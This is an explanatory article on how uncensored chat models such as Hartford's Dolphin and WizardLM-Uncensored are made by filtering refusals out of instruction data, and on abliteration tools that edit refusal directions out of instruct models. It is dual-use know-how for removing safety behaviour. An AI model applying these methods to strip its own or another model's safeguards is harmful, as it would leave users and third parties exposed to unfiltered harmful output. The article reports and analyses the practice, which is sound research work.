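# Dolphin and other uncensored models made by filtering refusals from instruction data

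## What is an uncensored fine-tune, and where did the Dolphin models come from?

An uncensored language model is a chat model whose makers have tried to stop it from refusing requests. Most such models come from hobbyists, who publish them on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models and datasets. The best known are by Eric Hartford, whom 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* describes as a former Microsoft software engineer. Hartford released WizardLM-Uncensored in May 2023 and followed it with a longer-lived series, Dolphin. Both are filtered fine-tunes. Hartford took the example conversations that teach a model to chat, deleted those with refusals or moralizing (unrequested ethical warnings and lectures), and trained a model on the rest.

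Researchers define "uncensored" differently. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime, apply the word to any model without content filtering and ethical safeguards. By that definition, the most downloaded uncensored model on Hugging Face is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from which nobody had removed anything. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, includes only models whose safety behavior someone removed on purpose. Lin and colleagues count 11,598 models and 10a Labs counts 3,471 originals, partly because their definitions differ and partly because Lin and colleagues include compressed copies, which make up about three quarters of their total.

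### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given some text, it estimates how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, and it writes by picking one token after another. If you ask it a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on instruction data, which pairs requests with answers to imitate. Further training on a smaller, chosen dataset is called fine-tuning, and the result here is an instruct model.

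The arithmetic hardly changes between the two stages. For a request $x$ and a sample answer with the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, fine-tuning adjusts the model so as to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Training makes each token of the sample answer more probable, given the request and the tokens before it. The sum has no term for whether an answer is good or bad, so if the sample answer is an apology and a refusal, the model becomes more likely to apologize and refuse on that request and others like it.

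In early 2023, the cheap way to get instruction data was to collect it from ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's base model, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. The Vicuna team had not set out to build a cautious model. They said they had not done enough to make it safe, and for the public demo they used a separate OpenAI filter to screen what users typed.

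Yet Vicuna and its contemporaries refused some requests. Hartford's *Uncensored Models* attributes this to their training data. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decline some requests, so the data that people collected from it contained refusals. A base model that learned to chat from this data also learned when to refuse and in what words. Hartford gives an example from the WizardLM dataset, a puzzle in which the user plays a spy who wants to hide a short message in a list of quotations about success. The sample answer declines on the ground that espionage is illegal or unethical. Training on this pair makes a model slightly more likely to refuse word puzzles about spies, which presumably neither OpenAI nor the WizardLM team intended.

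Hartford offers this as a practitioner's account, without an experiment to isolate the cause, but it fits what is known about imitation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and Wallace (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. The models learned its style well enough for crowd workers to rate them as competitive with ChatGPT, but did not learn its factual accuracy. A stock refusal should be especially easy to learn by imitation because it is nearly all style. It tends to open the same way and requires no knowledge of the subject.

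### From Vicuna to Dolphin

Other hobbyists had started deleting refusals from Vicuna's data before Hartford tried the approach. A model card (the description page that accompanies a model) by the Hugging Face user reeducator documents one stage of that effort, a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna with a dataset version dated May 2, 2023. Reeducator described the project as a work in progress and warned that some censorship might remain. The user had also changed the text that precedes each conversation to describe an assistant that never declines a sensitive request and to add an order not to refuse, so even at this early stage the project did not rely on cleaned data alone.

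Hartford rewrote the Vicuna script to work on WizardLM, another fine-tune of LLaMA. The WizardLM team had used gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, to rewrite prompts and produce 70,000 instruction pairs. In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, the programmer Simon Willison compared the files from before and after Hartford's filtering and found that 54,974 pairs remained, a loss of about a fifth. The shorter file has "unfiltered" in its name, which Willison found confusing. Hartford then trained LLaMA-7B on the remaining pairs, following the WizardLM team's procedure as closely as he could. The result differs from the original WizardLM mainly in the examples removed from its training data. The same project also produced versions with 13 and 30 billion parameters.

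Hartford told 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model" and that he was only separating alignment from instruction tuning, so that whoever runs a service can choose its rules. He did not want chatbots to go without rules. An operator could add them as a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that takes little compute to train and is applied on top of the model. Hartford uses "alignment" to cover refusals as well as what he sees as a liberal political slant and deference to American law. His filtering also targeted "biased answers", which are much harder to define than refusals.

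Dolphin applied the same idea to a far larger dataset. In June 2023 Microsoft researchers described Orca, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. Hartford writes in *Dolphin* that he expected Microsoft to release the model but perhaps not the data, so he decided to recreate the data with a team of open-source engineers. They took their requests from FLAN v2, a public collection of language tasks written as instructions. GPT-4 generated about a million answers and GPT-3.5 about 3.5 million. The team mostly kept to the Orca paper's mix of tasks and system prompts, which are texts placed before a conversation to set the model's role and rules. Then they filtered out refusals, evasions, "alignment" and bias.

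According to the model card for the LLaMA version of Hartford's *Dolphin*, the final dataset has 842,610 answers from GPT-4 and 2,625,353 from GPT-3.5. These totals also reflect the removal of duplicates and other cleaning, so the original number of refusals can't be worked out from them. Training took about 600 hours on eight H100 processors, and 404 Media reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing. The prompt format was close to Vicuna's, with an added field for the system prompt. In the card's example, the system prompt tells the model to act as an expert marine biologist, and the user asks for ten ways in which dolphins are superior to orcas. The card also includes a warning that the model will be highly compliant even with unethical requests, and that anyone who offers it as a service should first add their own alignment layer.

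Several related models were trained on similar data. *Wizard Vicuna 7B Uncensored* is LLaMA-7B trained on the Wizard-Vicuna dataset with the moralizing answers removed. Nous-Capybara, from the open-source group Nous Research, used a smaller dataset of roughly 20,000 conversations. *Nous-Capybara-3B V1.9* credits the data-writing methods behind WizardLM, Orca and Vicuna, among others, and Nous Research elsewhere calls the 34-billion-parameter version "un-aligned". Lin and colleagues report that the makers of the three datasets behind the 7-billion-parameter version had deliberately removed alignment content. One of the three, also named Capybara, was the most popular dataset in their survey, with 87 models trained on it.

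### Three ways to get a model that refuses less

Leaving refusals out of the data is only one way to make an uncensored model, and people often confuse it with training on harmful answers. Lin and colleagues call a dataset "de-aligned" if its makers have removed refusals and other content that reflects ethical norms, as Hartford did with his. They call a dataset "toxic" if it contains harmful content for the model to imitate.

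In the formula above, each refusal in the training data adds a term to the sum, and reducing that term makes refusals more probable. De-aligned data removes those terms without replacing them, while toxic data adds terms that make harmful answers more probable. A model trained on de-aligned data may never see an answer to a dangerous question, so it responds to one by generalizing from how it handles ordinary requests. Removing refusals therefore does not guarantee that the model will answer every question, although Lin and colleagues write that a de-aligned model does. The people doing the work seem to have known this, since reeducator warned about leftover censorship.

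Toxic data is the more common of the two routes. Lin and colleagues identified 398 toxic datasets and 161 de-aligned ones, and traced 454 models to toxic data and 183 to de-aligned data. These counts depend on what uploaders disclosed, and most uploaders of fine-tuned models did not list their datasets. Each route also contributes to the other. Language models wrote at least 55 of the toxic datasets, and the makers of 11 of those credit an uncensored model. A Dolphin model wrote one of the 11, a collection of racist text.

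Ablation, which hobbyists call abliteration, edits a finished instruct model that already refuses, and it needs no instruction data. Researchers had found that refusals in such models depend on a specific direction in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Ablating a model means estimating this direction, usually by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, and then editing the model so that it can no longer represent the direction. The rest of the model's original training stays more or less in place, including whatever its developer taught it about tone, caution and its own identity. A filtered fine-tune that starts from a base model never had that training, though it may have copied some of the same habits from ChatGPT. Lin and colleagues counted 548 ablated models as of July 2025.

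Most new uncensored models are now made by ablation, which has become far more common than filtering. In late 2025 a programmer released Heretic, a tool that performs ablation with a single command. 10a Labs found no Heretic models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of the new original uncensored models that month. The share was 54% in the first quarter of 2026. Hobbyists produced about 89 original uncensored models a month before Heretic's release and about 338 a month after it. Some makers still use filtering, including one who goes by SicariusSicariiStuff and has done so since January 2024.

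Dolphin itself has moved in that direction. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned a 24-billion-parameter Dolphin from the creator of the series. 10a Labs describe it as a product of both fine-tuning and orthogonalization, a form of ablation that edits the model's weights. The name "Dolphin" no longer guarantees that a model was uncensored by filtering its training data. Interpreting a test result for "Dolphin" therefore requires knowing which version was tested, what model it started from and how its makers dealt with refusals.

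### Helpful-only models and model organisms

AI developers themselves want models that do not refuse, for use in research and testing. They train these "helpful-only" models to do what the user asks, but not to avoid harm, and normally keep them in-house.

Safety researchers care about helpful-only models mainly because refusals make it hard to measure what a model can do. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester does not learn whether it could have helped, and someone who later removes the refusals may find that it can. Helpful-only models are also useful for work that safety-trained models tend to refuse, such as writing attacks to test another model's safeguards.

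A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose. If the starting model already refuses many of the test questions, researchers find it hard to tell the effects of the planted flaw from those of the earlier safety training, so a helpful-only model is an attractive place to start. Most researchers outside the large developers don't have access to one, but they can download Dolphin, its relatives and many ablated models for free.

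## How are refusals found and removed from the data?

The usual refusal filter is a text search. A short program goes through the instruction data one pair at a time and looks in each answer for phrases typical of refusals and moral warnings. If it finds one, it deletes the whole pair, including the request. For a dataset $D$ of requests $x$ and answers $y$, and a list of phrases $L$, the filter keeps

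$$D' = \{(x, y) \in D : y \text{ contains no phrase in } L\}$$

This condition depends only on the wording of the answer, not on what the user asked, so the program treats a refusal to help with a crime the same way as an apology for a missing attachment.

Makers of filtered datasets rarely publish their methods. Lin and colleagues identified 161 de-aligned datasets with a classifier trained partly on 39 hand-labeled ones. The makers of 36 write that they removed alignment-related conversations from a raw dataset. Another 53 are mergers of datasets that were already de-aligned, and the origin of the rest is unknown. Lin and colleagues could trace only 12 of the 161 to a filtering script, so there is direct evidence of the method for about 7% of the datasets. The eight scripts used for these 12 work by keyword matching, with 227 phrases in all. Errors in a phrase list can spread much further,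 because hobbyists borrow scripts from one another, as Hartford did, and a merged dataset inherits the mistakes of all its sources.

### What a phrase list gets wrong

Hartford's filter looks for listed words and phrases, so it can miss a refusal that contains none of them. The spy puzzle in the WizardLM data involves a message hidden in a list of quotations. Its sample answer contains the listed phrase "I cannot assist", so the filter deletes the pair. If ChatGPT had instead replied that secrecy damages trust between nations and offered five new quotations about honesty, the user would still have no hidden message. But because that answer contains no apology or mention of being an AI, the filter would keep it unless some other word matched the list.

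A filter's makers can try to catch such answers with broader terms. Willison found that the list in Hartford's script also included the single word "respectful". That word will catch some lectures that contain no stock refusal phrase, but it will also catch an answer about how to write a respectful letter of resignation. Any broad term will remove some harmless answers in this way, because the filter only matches words.

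To check whether filtering had worked, Lin and colleagues searched 500 answers from one de-aligned dataset for the 227 phrases and found none. The search could not detect refusals worded differently, so if the dataset's makers had filtered with the same or similar phrases, it would find nothing however many other refusals remained. The same search matched an average of 58 answers out of 500 in seven datasets that still had their safety content, and an average of 96.5 in two toxic datasets. Either toxic datasets contain a surprising number of refusals or the phrases often appear in other kinds of text.

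The opposite error, deleting harmless answers, is easier to document because anyone can compare a dataset before and after filtering. Willison did this for WizardLM. He matched the two versions by request and found the 15,026 pairs that had been removed, or 21.5% of the original 70,000. Reading random samples of ten, he soon came across pairs that seemed to have been deleted by accident. In one, the user asks for the most frequent digit in a text but supplies no text, and the answer apologizes and asks for it. The reply contains no moralizing, but the filter deleted it because it included "I'm sorry," which was on the filter's list.

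The model card for QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* describes the deleted answers as ones that contained "alignment / moralizing". (QuixiAI is the current name of Hartford's group on Hugging Face.) The filter was meant to delete those answers, but Willison's sample shows that it deleted others too. He did not count how many of the 15,026 were mistakes, so the 21.5% is only the share of answers that matched the list. The true share of refusals in the original data could be much lower, or in principle higher, since the filter missed some refusals.

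*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), a study of refusals in public training data, separates refusals on grounds of law, privacy or decency from answers in which the model is unable to do the task. The second group is large and includes cases where the model lacks a document it needs, cannot produce images or has no knowledge of recent events, as well as cases where the user's request makes no sense. Von Recum and colleagues collected more than 8,600 refusals of both sorts, including 1,315 from OpenOrca, another public dataset modeled on Microsoft's Orca. A phrase filter does not distinguish the honest "cannot" answers from the other refusals, because both open with the same apologies.

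The spy puzzle shows how close the two can be. The user wants the last letters of the quotations to spell "MEET ME TONIGHT", which takes thirteen quotations, but the list has only five. Even a willing assistant would have had to point this out or add more quotations. If it had apologized for the problem first, the filter would have deleted that answer too.

Deleting such answers may make a model more likely to make things up, because it sees fewer examples of an assistant admitting that it lacks something. This is an inference from work on other models. Von Recum and colleagues write that refusals in training data strongly affect how often a model makes things up, and they cite work in which adding examples of justified refusal improved performance on questions that a model could not answer.

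Bias is even harder to filter than refusals, which at least have stock wording. A reader commenting on Hartford's post about uncensored models asked how anyone could identify biased answers automatically, and whether removing them would simply push the model toward the bias of whoever wrote the filter. The objection is a good one, because two answers about the minimum wage can lean in opposite directions while using the same vocabulary and polite tone, and no list of phrases will separate them. A filter can delete answers containing words that its author associates with a certain outlook, such as words about ethics or respect. That changes the mix of opinions in the data, but there is no neutral point against which to check the result. Von Recum and colleagues avoided a similar question by classifying refusals without judging which ones were appropriate, reasoning that the answer varies with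 culture, law and personal view.

### How much did Dolphin lose?

Dolphin's published counts appear to give a refusal rate for ChatGPT's answers to ordinary requests. The table compares the sizes Hartford announced with those on his later model card.

| Model that wrote the answers | Announced | After processing | Total drop | Estimated drop without the later removal of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
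| GPT-4 | about 1,000,000 | 842,610 | 16% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 | about 3,500,000 | 2,625,353 | 25% | 21% |

The total drops of 16% and 25% include duplicates and other cleaning, so the last column gives estimates that exclude the duplicates. Hartford's file listing for the dataset includes the uncensored data before and after a round of deduplication, which shrank the GPT-4 file from 1.6 to 1.52 gigabytes and the GPT-3.5 file from 4.8 to 4.54, or about 5% each. If the duplicates were of average length and the model card's counts refer to the smaller files, filtering and other cleaning together removed roughly 11% of the GPT-4 answers and 21% of the GPT-3.5 answers.

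Those figures aren't refusal rates, because Hartford doesn't separate cleaning from filtering. The announced totals are also round numbers, and if the GPT-4 set held 950,000 answers, its total drop would be 11% instead of 16%. If Dolphin's filter resembled WizardLM's, some of the deleted answers were surely harmless. The FLAN requests were mostly ordinary language exercises, so GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have declined a fifth of them on moral grounds. More likely, many answers contained a listed phrase for some other reason, or cleaning removed a lot of them.

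Later Dolphin models did not necessarily use all of this data. According to a reply in *Did you use flan1m (1M GPT-4 completions) or flan5m (5M GPT-3.5 completions)*, a discussion opened by AlexiaJM, the model in question used the longest 400,000 GPT-4 answers and a dataset called Airoboros. The reply equates "longest" with "best" and is not about refusals. But choosing by length probably also removes refusals, whatever their wording, because stock refusals are short. The refusals that von Recum and colleagues collected averaged 377 characters, about a short paragraph.

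### Could the leftover refusals still teach a model to refuse?

No filter catches everything, and a small miss rate can leave many examples in a large dataset. If a dataset has $N$ pairs, a share $r$ of them are refusals and the filter catches a share $c$ of those, then the number that survive is

$$N \cdot r \cdot (1 - c)$$

Suppose, as an illustration, that 5% of the original WizardLM answers were refusals and that the filter caught 90% of them. Both numbers are assumptions. Of the 3,500 refusals, 350 would remain, making up 0.64% of the 54,974 remaining pairs. If only 1% of Dolphin's 4.5 million answers were refusals, the same filter would leave 4,500 of them, or 0.13% of the final data.

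Early evidence that such small amounts could matter came from research on making models safer. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested how little safety data this takes. The researchers trained the base models LLaMA and Falcon on 20,000 ordinary instruction pairs mixed with 100 to 2,000 pairs in which a harmful request gets a safe answer, usually a refusal. Without the safety pairs, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious requests the researchers read. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety pairs, 0.5% of the mixture, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious on more than half of a set of harmless questions that only sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

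The 350 refusals in the WizardLM illustration fall inside this range, both as a number and as a share of the data. The 4,500 in the Dolphin illustration are more than Bianchi and colleagues used, but a much smaller share. The experiment can't show whether the number or the share matters, because they kept the number of ordinary pairs at 20,000 throughout.

Leftover refusals also differ in quality from the examples Bianchi and colleagues used, so a few hundred of them could have less effect than the same number of chosen ones. Bianchi and colleagues took their requests from a collection of deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers, and they reviewed the safe answers by hand. Leftover refusals are haphazard, and some concern spy puzzles. How well they generalize may depend on details such as how the requests are phrased. When Bianchi and colleagues phrased the harmful requests in training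 as questions ("How do I...?"), the resulting models were more likely to comply with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") than models trained on instructions.

However, the refusals that a phrase list misses may affect a model just as strongly as the ones it catches. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split safety answers into a stock refusal sentence and the reasons that follow it. They trained base models on different parts, using 1,024 ordinary pairs and 256 safety pairs for each model. In one version, the safety answers gave only the reasons, for instance that the act is illegal and can injure people. A list of stock phrases is most likely to miss this kind of answer.

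Models trained only on the reasons for refusing still refused nearly all harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 6% of those in another set, MaliciousInstruct. After training on complete refusals, it complied with 2% of each. Mistral-7B complied with 4% and 6% after training on reasons alone, and with 1% and 0% after training on complete refusals. The experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse from answers that never openly decline, but safety pairs made up a fifth of the training data, so it doesn't test the effect of very small amounts.

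The two versions differed much more on harmless requests that sound harmful. Llama answered 71% of one such set after training on reasons alone and 39% after training on complete refusals. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock sentence teaches a model to react to alarming words, while the reasons teach it to consider what the user wants. If leftover refusals work the same way, an imperfect filter would reduce a model's refusals of harmless requests more than its refusals of harmful ones.

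In a further experiment, Kim and Kim restored the stock sentence only where the harmful request contained a particular word. They trained a separate model for each of five words (*drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* and *shoot*), with about 51 affected answers in each case, or 4% of the training data. Each model then answered fewer harmless questions containing its word. For *shoot*, the rate fell from 88% to 72%, while the models trained on the other words still answered at least 88% of the same questions. The five drops ranged from 6 to 24 percentage points. The largest was for *money*, though the other models also answered fewer of the *money* questions. This suggests that in filtered data, it matters how leftover refusals cluster as well as how many there are. Fifty refusals on one topic could make a model more likely to refuse harmless questions about it, even if the model answers nearly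 everything else.

Kim and Kim also got refusals without any fine-tuning. They placed five worked examples before a base model's input, three ordinary and two about harmful requests. When the two safety examples gave only reasons, Llama complied with 6% of the requests in both harmful sets, and Mistral with 0% and 4%. So a base model can start refusing after very few cues, at least when they are in its prompt. Cues scattered through a training set of several million pairs are much weaker, and a few thousand leftover refusals in Dolphin's data may or may not have been enough to teach the model to refuse. But the experiments do rule out the assumption that a filter with a 90% success rate removes 90% of the behavior.

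### Filters that judge meaning

Researchers can use a language model to classify whether an answer is a refusal, based on both the request and the answer. They already do this with training data and model outputs, mostly to study refusals or measure safety.

Von Recum and colleagues used a search to reduce the number of answers a language model had to judge, which takes far less computation than having a large model read millions of them. They began with a small set of known refusals and converted every pair in a dataset into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the embeddings of the known refusals, looked for other pairs close to that average, and had a language model check the best candidates. They added the confirmed refusals to the set and repeated the search. The method can find refusals that share no phrase with the original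 ones, but it may miss refusals that are unlike all of them.

Their results also show that the reason for some refusals is unclear. Four people sorted about 500 of the collected refusals by reason, and all four chose the same category in only 27% of cases. The researchers had deliberately picked unusual examples, which made the task harder than it would be on a random sample. But many refusals included no reason, so the annotators had to guess it from the request. Anyone using a language model to delete moral refusals while keeping honest admissions of inability would face the same problem.

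Judges do well on the simpler question of whether an answer complies or refuses. Kim and Kim used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which classified 118 of 120 test answers correctly. Half of those answers were refusals, though, and refusals are much rarer in instruction data. Suppose 1% of a million answers are refusals, and a judge is right 98% of the time on both kinds. It would find 9,800 of the 10,000 refusals and miss 200, while a phrase list that catches 90% would miss 1,000. The judge would also flag 19,800 ordinary answers, so two thirds of the answers it deleted would not be refusals. This is probably a good tradeoff for someone making an uncensored model, since losing 2% of the ordinary data does little harm and each missed refusal works against the purpose.

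The judge's accuracy depends heavily on its prompt. Kim and Kim found that their original prompt counted as compliant many answers that looked compliant but dodged the request or buried it in caveats. On harmless questions, its agreement with human readers was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A stricter prompt for the same model raised this to 0.81, while WildGuard, a ready-made classifier, reached 0.60. Hartford wanted to remove this kind of evasive answer, and a phrase list can't detect it, so a judge would help only if its prompt described such answers well.

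Phrase lists may be even less useful for newer instruction data collected from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that common refusal phrases are a less reliable sign of refusal in these models. This is likely because a model can consider refusing and then comply, or consider complying and then refuse. If so, filtering the full text by phrase would delete some helpful answers because the chain of thought contains a refusal phrase.

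The eight scripts that Lin and colleagues found in 2025 still relied on keywords. A keyword script is free, takes little time to run on millions of answers, and can be copied from a previous project. A judge model could replace the script for finding refusals, but to find bias it would need a prompt that defines bias, which raises the objection from Hartford's reader again. According to Quixi AI, Hartford has since added labels to datasets to help users filter them, which leaves more of the decision about what to delete to the person who trains the model.

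## Does it matter whether training starts from a base or an instruct model?

The starting model matters a lot because every fine-tune inherits what that model has already learned, and data filtered to remove refusals contains almost nothing about how to respond to harmful requests.

Call the system prompt $s$, the request $x$ and the answer $y$. Fine-tuning on the filtered dataset $D'$ adjusts the model's weights, written $\theta$, to minimize

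$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,x,y) \in D'} \log p_\theta(y \mid s, x)$$

Each term covers one whole answer and is the token-by-token sum given earlier for a single pair. The system prompt and the request appear only as conditions, so the model learns to write answers but not requests. The settings Hartford published in *Dolphin 2.9.3 Mistral Nemo 12b* restrict the loss this way.

When the filter deletes a refusal, it also deletes the request. Suppose ChatGPT declined to help someone plan a burglary. Once that pair is gone, no term in the sum involves the burglary request, so the model's answer to it has no effect on the loss $L$. A model that always helps with burglaries would have the same loss as one that always refuses, if they did equally well on the remaining requests. Whether the trained model helps therefore depends on the starting model and on how training on other requests carries over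 to burglary.

The usual check on training can't detect the difference either. For Dolphin 2.9.3, Hartford held back 1% of the data as a test. The loss on it ended at about 0.56 per token, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of $e^{-0.56}$, or 57%. But the held-back examples came from the same filtered files, so they measure how well the model imitates answers to ordinary requests, and a model that refused every harmful request could score just as well.

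Apart from accidental deletions, filtering removes only the requests that ChatGPT declined, so the remaining examples on sensitive subjects are ones it was willing to answer. A model trained on them may learn that an assistant will discuss the history of poisons or explain how a lock works. But the data contains few or no answers to the kinds of requests that ChatGPT declined, and those are the requests for which people want an uncensored model.

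### What the starting model contributes

A base model has not yet learned to act as an assistant. During fine-tuning it sees many requests, nearly all with helpful answers, and the simplest pattern to learn is to answer whatever the user asks. If the model extends this pattern to harmful requests, it will comply with them even though it saw no examples of doing so. The experiment by Bianchi and colleagues suggests that this mostly happens, because their LLaMA-7B gave unsafe answers to most malicious requests when trained without safety examples. Some base models fine-tuned on filtered data still refuse, partly because the web text in their pretraining data contains many refusals and much moralizing.

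An instruct model has usually already learned to refuse some requests, and refusal filtering doesn't add helpful answers to those requests. Suppose the model refuses a certain request with 99% probability. A training pair with a helpful answer to that request would add at least $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6, to the loss, and training could reduce this only by making the refusal less likely. The filtered data instead consists of ordinary requests that the instruct model already answers well, so training has less to change.

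The habit of refusing can weaken anyway, because the same weights produce both the refusals and the ordinary answers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary public instruction data. Both models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, though the increase was smaller than after training on deliberately harmful examples. Later researchers have found similar weakening in other models, and the size of the effect varies with the data and the amount of training.

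If someone fine-tuned a base model and its instruct version on the same filtered data, the instruct version would probably refuse less than it did before, but more than the fine-tuned base model. A proper test would need two runs that differed only in their starting model.

### Hartford's trial with Mistral 7B

Hartford seems to have done something close to this, but mentioned it only in passing. In *Model is not uncensored*, the Hugging Face user unalignedman complained that a Dolphin based on Mistral 7B had declined to explain how to make an illegal drug. The user had noticed that the base Mistral model would complete anything while Mistral's instruct version refused, and asked which one Hartford had used. Hartford replied that he had tried the instruct model, "didn't like how it turned out" and retrained from the base model.

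He did not explain what he disliked. The instruct version may have refused more, written worse, or followed system prompts badly, and he gave no scores for either attempt. His choice of the base model is still useful information, because he is the best-known maker of these models and he tried both. The complaint is also evidence that starting from a base model doesn't guarantee compliance.

In the same exchange, Hartford said that by "uncensored" he meant that the instruction data had no refusals in it. He was not training the model to be either censored or uncensored. Training it to be uncensored would take many examples of unethical answers, which he was unwilling to provide. Anyone else who won't provide such examples has a good reason to start from a base model, which has no trained refusals to overcome.

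A base model also suits Hartford's goal. In his post on uncensored models, he argues that people should be able to build their own alignment, and that they need an unaligned instruct model to add it to. If he had started from Mistral's instruct version, an operator's rules would be added to whatever remained of Mistral's.

### What the Dolphin models started from

Hartford's original recipe was to take a base model, remove refusals from the instruction data and then train exactly as the makers of the unfiltered model had. Dolphin had no unfiltered original it could follow as closely as WizardLM-Uncensored followed its own. The table therefore shows which of eleven Dolphin versions fit the recipe in a looser sense, meaning they were trained from a base model on filtered data, with no other treatment for refusals.

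| Version | Starting model | Treatment of refusals | Fits the original recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Dolphin | LLaMA 13B, base | Filtered data | Yes |
| 2.2 70B | StellarBright, derived from Llama 2 | Filtered data | Unclear |
| 2.2.1 Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, base | Filtered data | Yes |
| 2.5 Mixtral | Mixtral 8x7B, probably base | Filtered data | Probably |
| 2.9 Llama 3 | Llama 3 8B, base | Filtered data | Yes |
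| 2.9.3 Mistral Nemo | Mistral Nemo 12B, base | Filtered data | Yes |
| 3.0 Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 8B, type not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
| Venice Edition | Mistral Small 24B, instruct | Fine-tuning and ablation | No |
| X1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | Fine-tuning on undisclosed data | No |
| X1 405B | Tülu 3 405B, instruct | Anti-refusal training in two stages | No |
| X1 Trinity Nano | Trinity Nano, instruct | Anti-refusal training by reinforcement learning | No |

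The first Dolphin was trained from the original LLaMA, according to its model card. Hartford had also announced plans to train on other "foundational models", including Falcon and MPT. According to Hartford, the team made three passes through the GPT-3.5 answers and two and a half through the GPT-4 answers, stopping each time to avoid overfitting. Counting repeats, that is about ten million answers. LLaMA had no assistant behavior of its own, so Dolphin's came almost entirely from those answers.

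In *dolphin-2.2.1-mistral-7b*, the model card for the October 2023 Mistral version, Hartford writes only that the model is "based on mistralAI", which could mean a base or an instruct model. In a copy of the card's source, Hugging Face's *Dolphin-2.2.1-mistral-7b*, those words link to Mistral-7B-v0.1, the base model. This agrees with what Hartford told unalignedman.

Hartford released version 2.2.1 to correct its predecessor, which was "too compliant even when the request made no sense". He blamed overfitting, but the filter may have contributed, since phrase lists also delete answers in which an assistant points out that a request is impossible or incomplete. A model trained from a base model can learn such answers only from the filtered data, whereas an instruct model may already have been trained to give them.

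Dolphin's makers identify the starting model most explicitly for versions 2.9 and 2.9.3. Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes (2024), in *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b*, ask researchers to cite the model as "Fine-tuned from Meta-Llama-3-8B", Meta's name for the base version. For 2.9.3, the published settings name both the base model and the 15 data files. Nine of the files have "unfiltered" in their names, the label Hartford gave the WizardLM data after removing its refusals, and another has "norefusals". The settings also show that training updated each main type of weight matrix in only 20 of the model's 40 layers. Half of those matrices therefore stayed as Mistral had left them, so a fine-tune can owe much to its starting model.

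It is slightly less certain that the Mixtral version started from a base model. In *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, Hartford recounts that he began training the day after Mistral released the model in December 2023, then restarted twice as the software and the official files changed. He writes in the model card, *Dolphin 2.5 Mixtral 8x7b*, that "the base model has 32k context", but hobbyists often call any starting model a base model. The version otherwise fits the recipe. Hartford had planned to make Dolphin more compliant by adding direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to favor one answer over another. He found the model uncensored enough without it, though he advised users to encourage compliance through the system prompt.

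The Dolphin team uses "base" loosely on the model card for the 70-billion-parameter Dolphin 2.2. The team started from StellarBright, which it calls a base model and traces to Llama 2, but StellarBright is not Meta's own release. A researcher who doesn't know how StellarBright's makers trained it can't assume that this Dolphin started without assistant habits.

Dolphin 3.0, from December 2024, is harder to classify. In *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury do not state in the text whether they started from the base or instruct version of Llama 3.1. They also leave out the sentence from earlier model cards about filtering the data to remove alignment and bias. They credit a reward model, which scores the quality of answers, with helping to filter the datasets, but they don't mention refusals. Hartford may well have removed some refusals, because Quixi AI lists four of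 the datasets among those he labeled for filtering.

One of the datasets used for Dolphin 3.0 is the instruction data for Tülu 3, a family of models that the research institute AllenAI made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1. Tülu 3's training included safety data. If any of this was in the copy used for Dolphin 3.0 and nobody filtered it out, the model would have learned refusals from its own fine-tuning data, even if it started from a base model.

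The Hugging Face page for the 8-billion-parameter Dolphin 3.0 lists the base version of Llama 3.1 in its "model tree", a display of the model's ancestry. This doesn't establish where training started, because the tree can show the original ancestor instead of the immediate starting point. Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* has Mistral's 24-billion-parameter base model in its tree, although its makers built it on the Venice Edition, which came from Mistral's instruct model. The tree for Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 R1 Mistral 24B* shows the same base model, so that version's starting point is uncertain too.

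### Why later versions start from instruct models

The Venice Edition of 2025 clearly departs from the recipe. The Dolphin team (2025) names Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 as its starting model, as does OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), a listing on a marketplace for AI models. The Dolphin team's model card gives no method or training data, but 10a Labs, citing Venice.ai, describes a combination of fine-tuning and ablation. Ablation makes sense with this starting model because it acts on the refusals that Mistral's training had put there, which filtered data would leave mostly intact.

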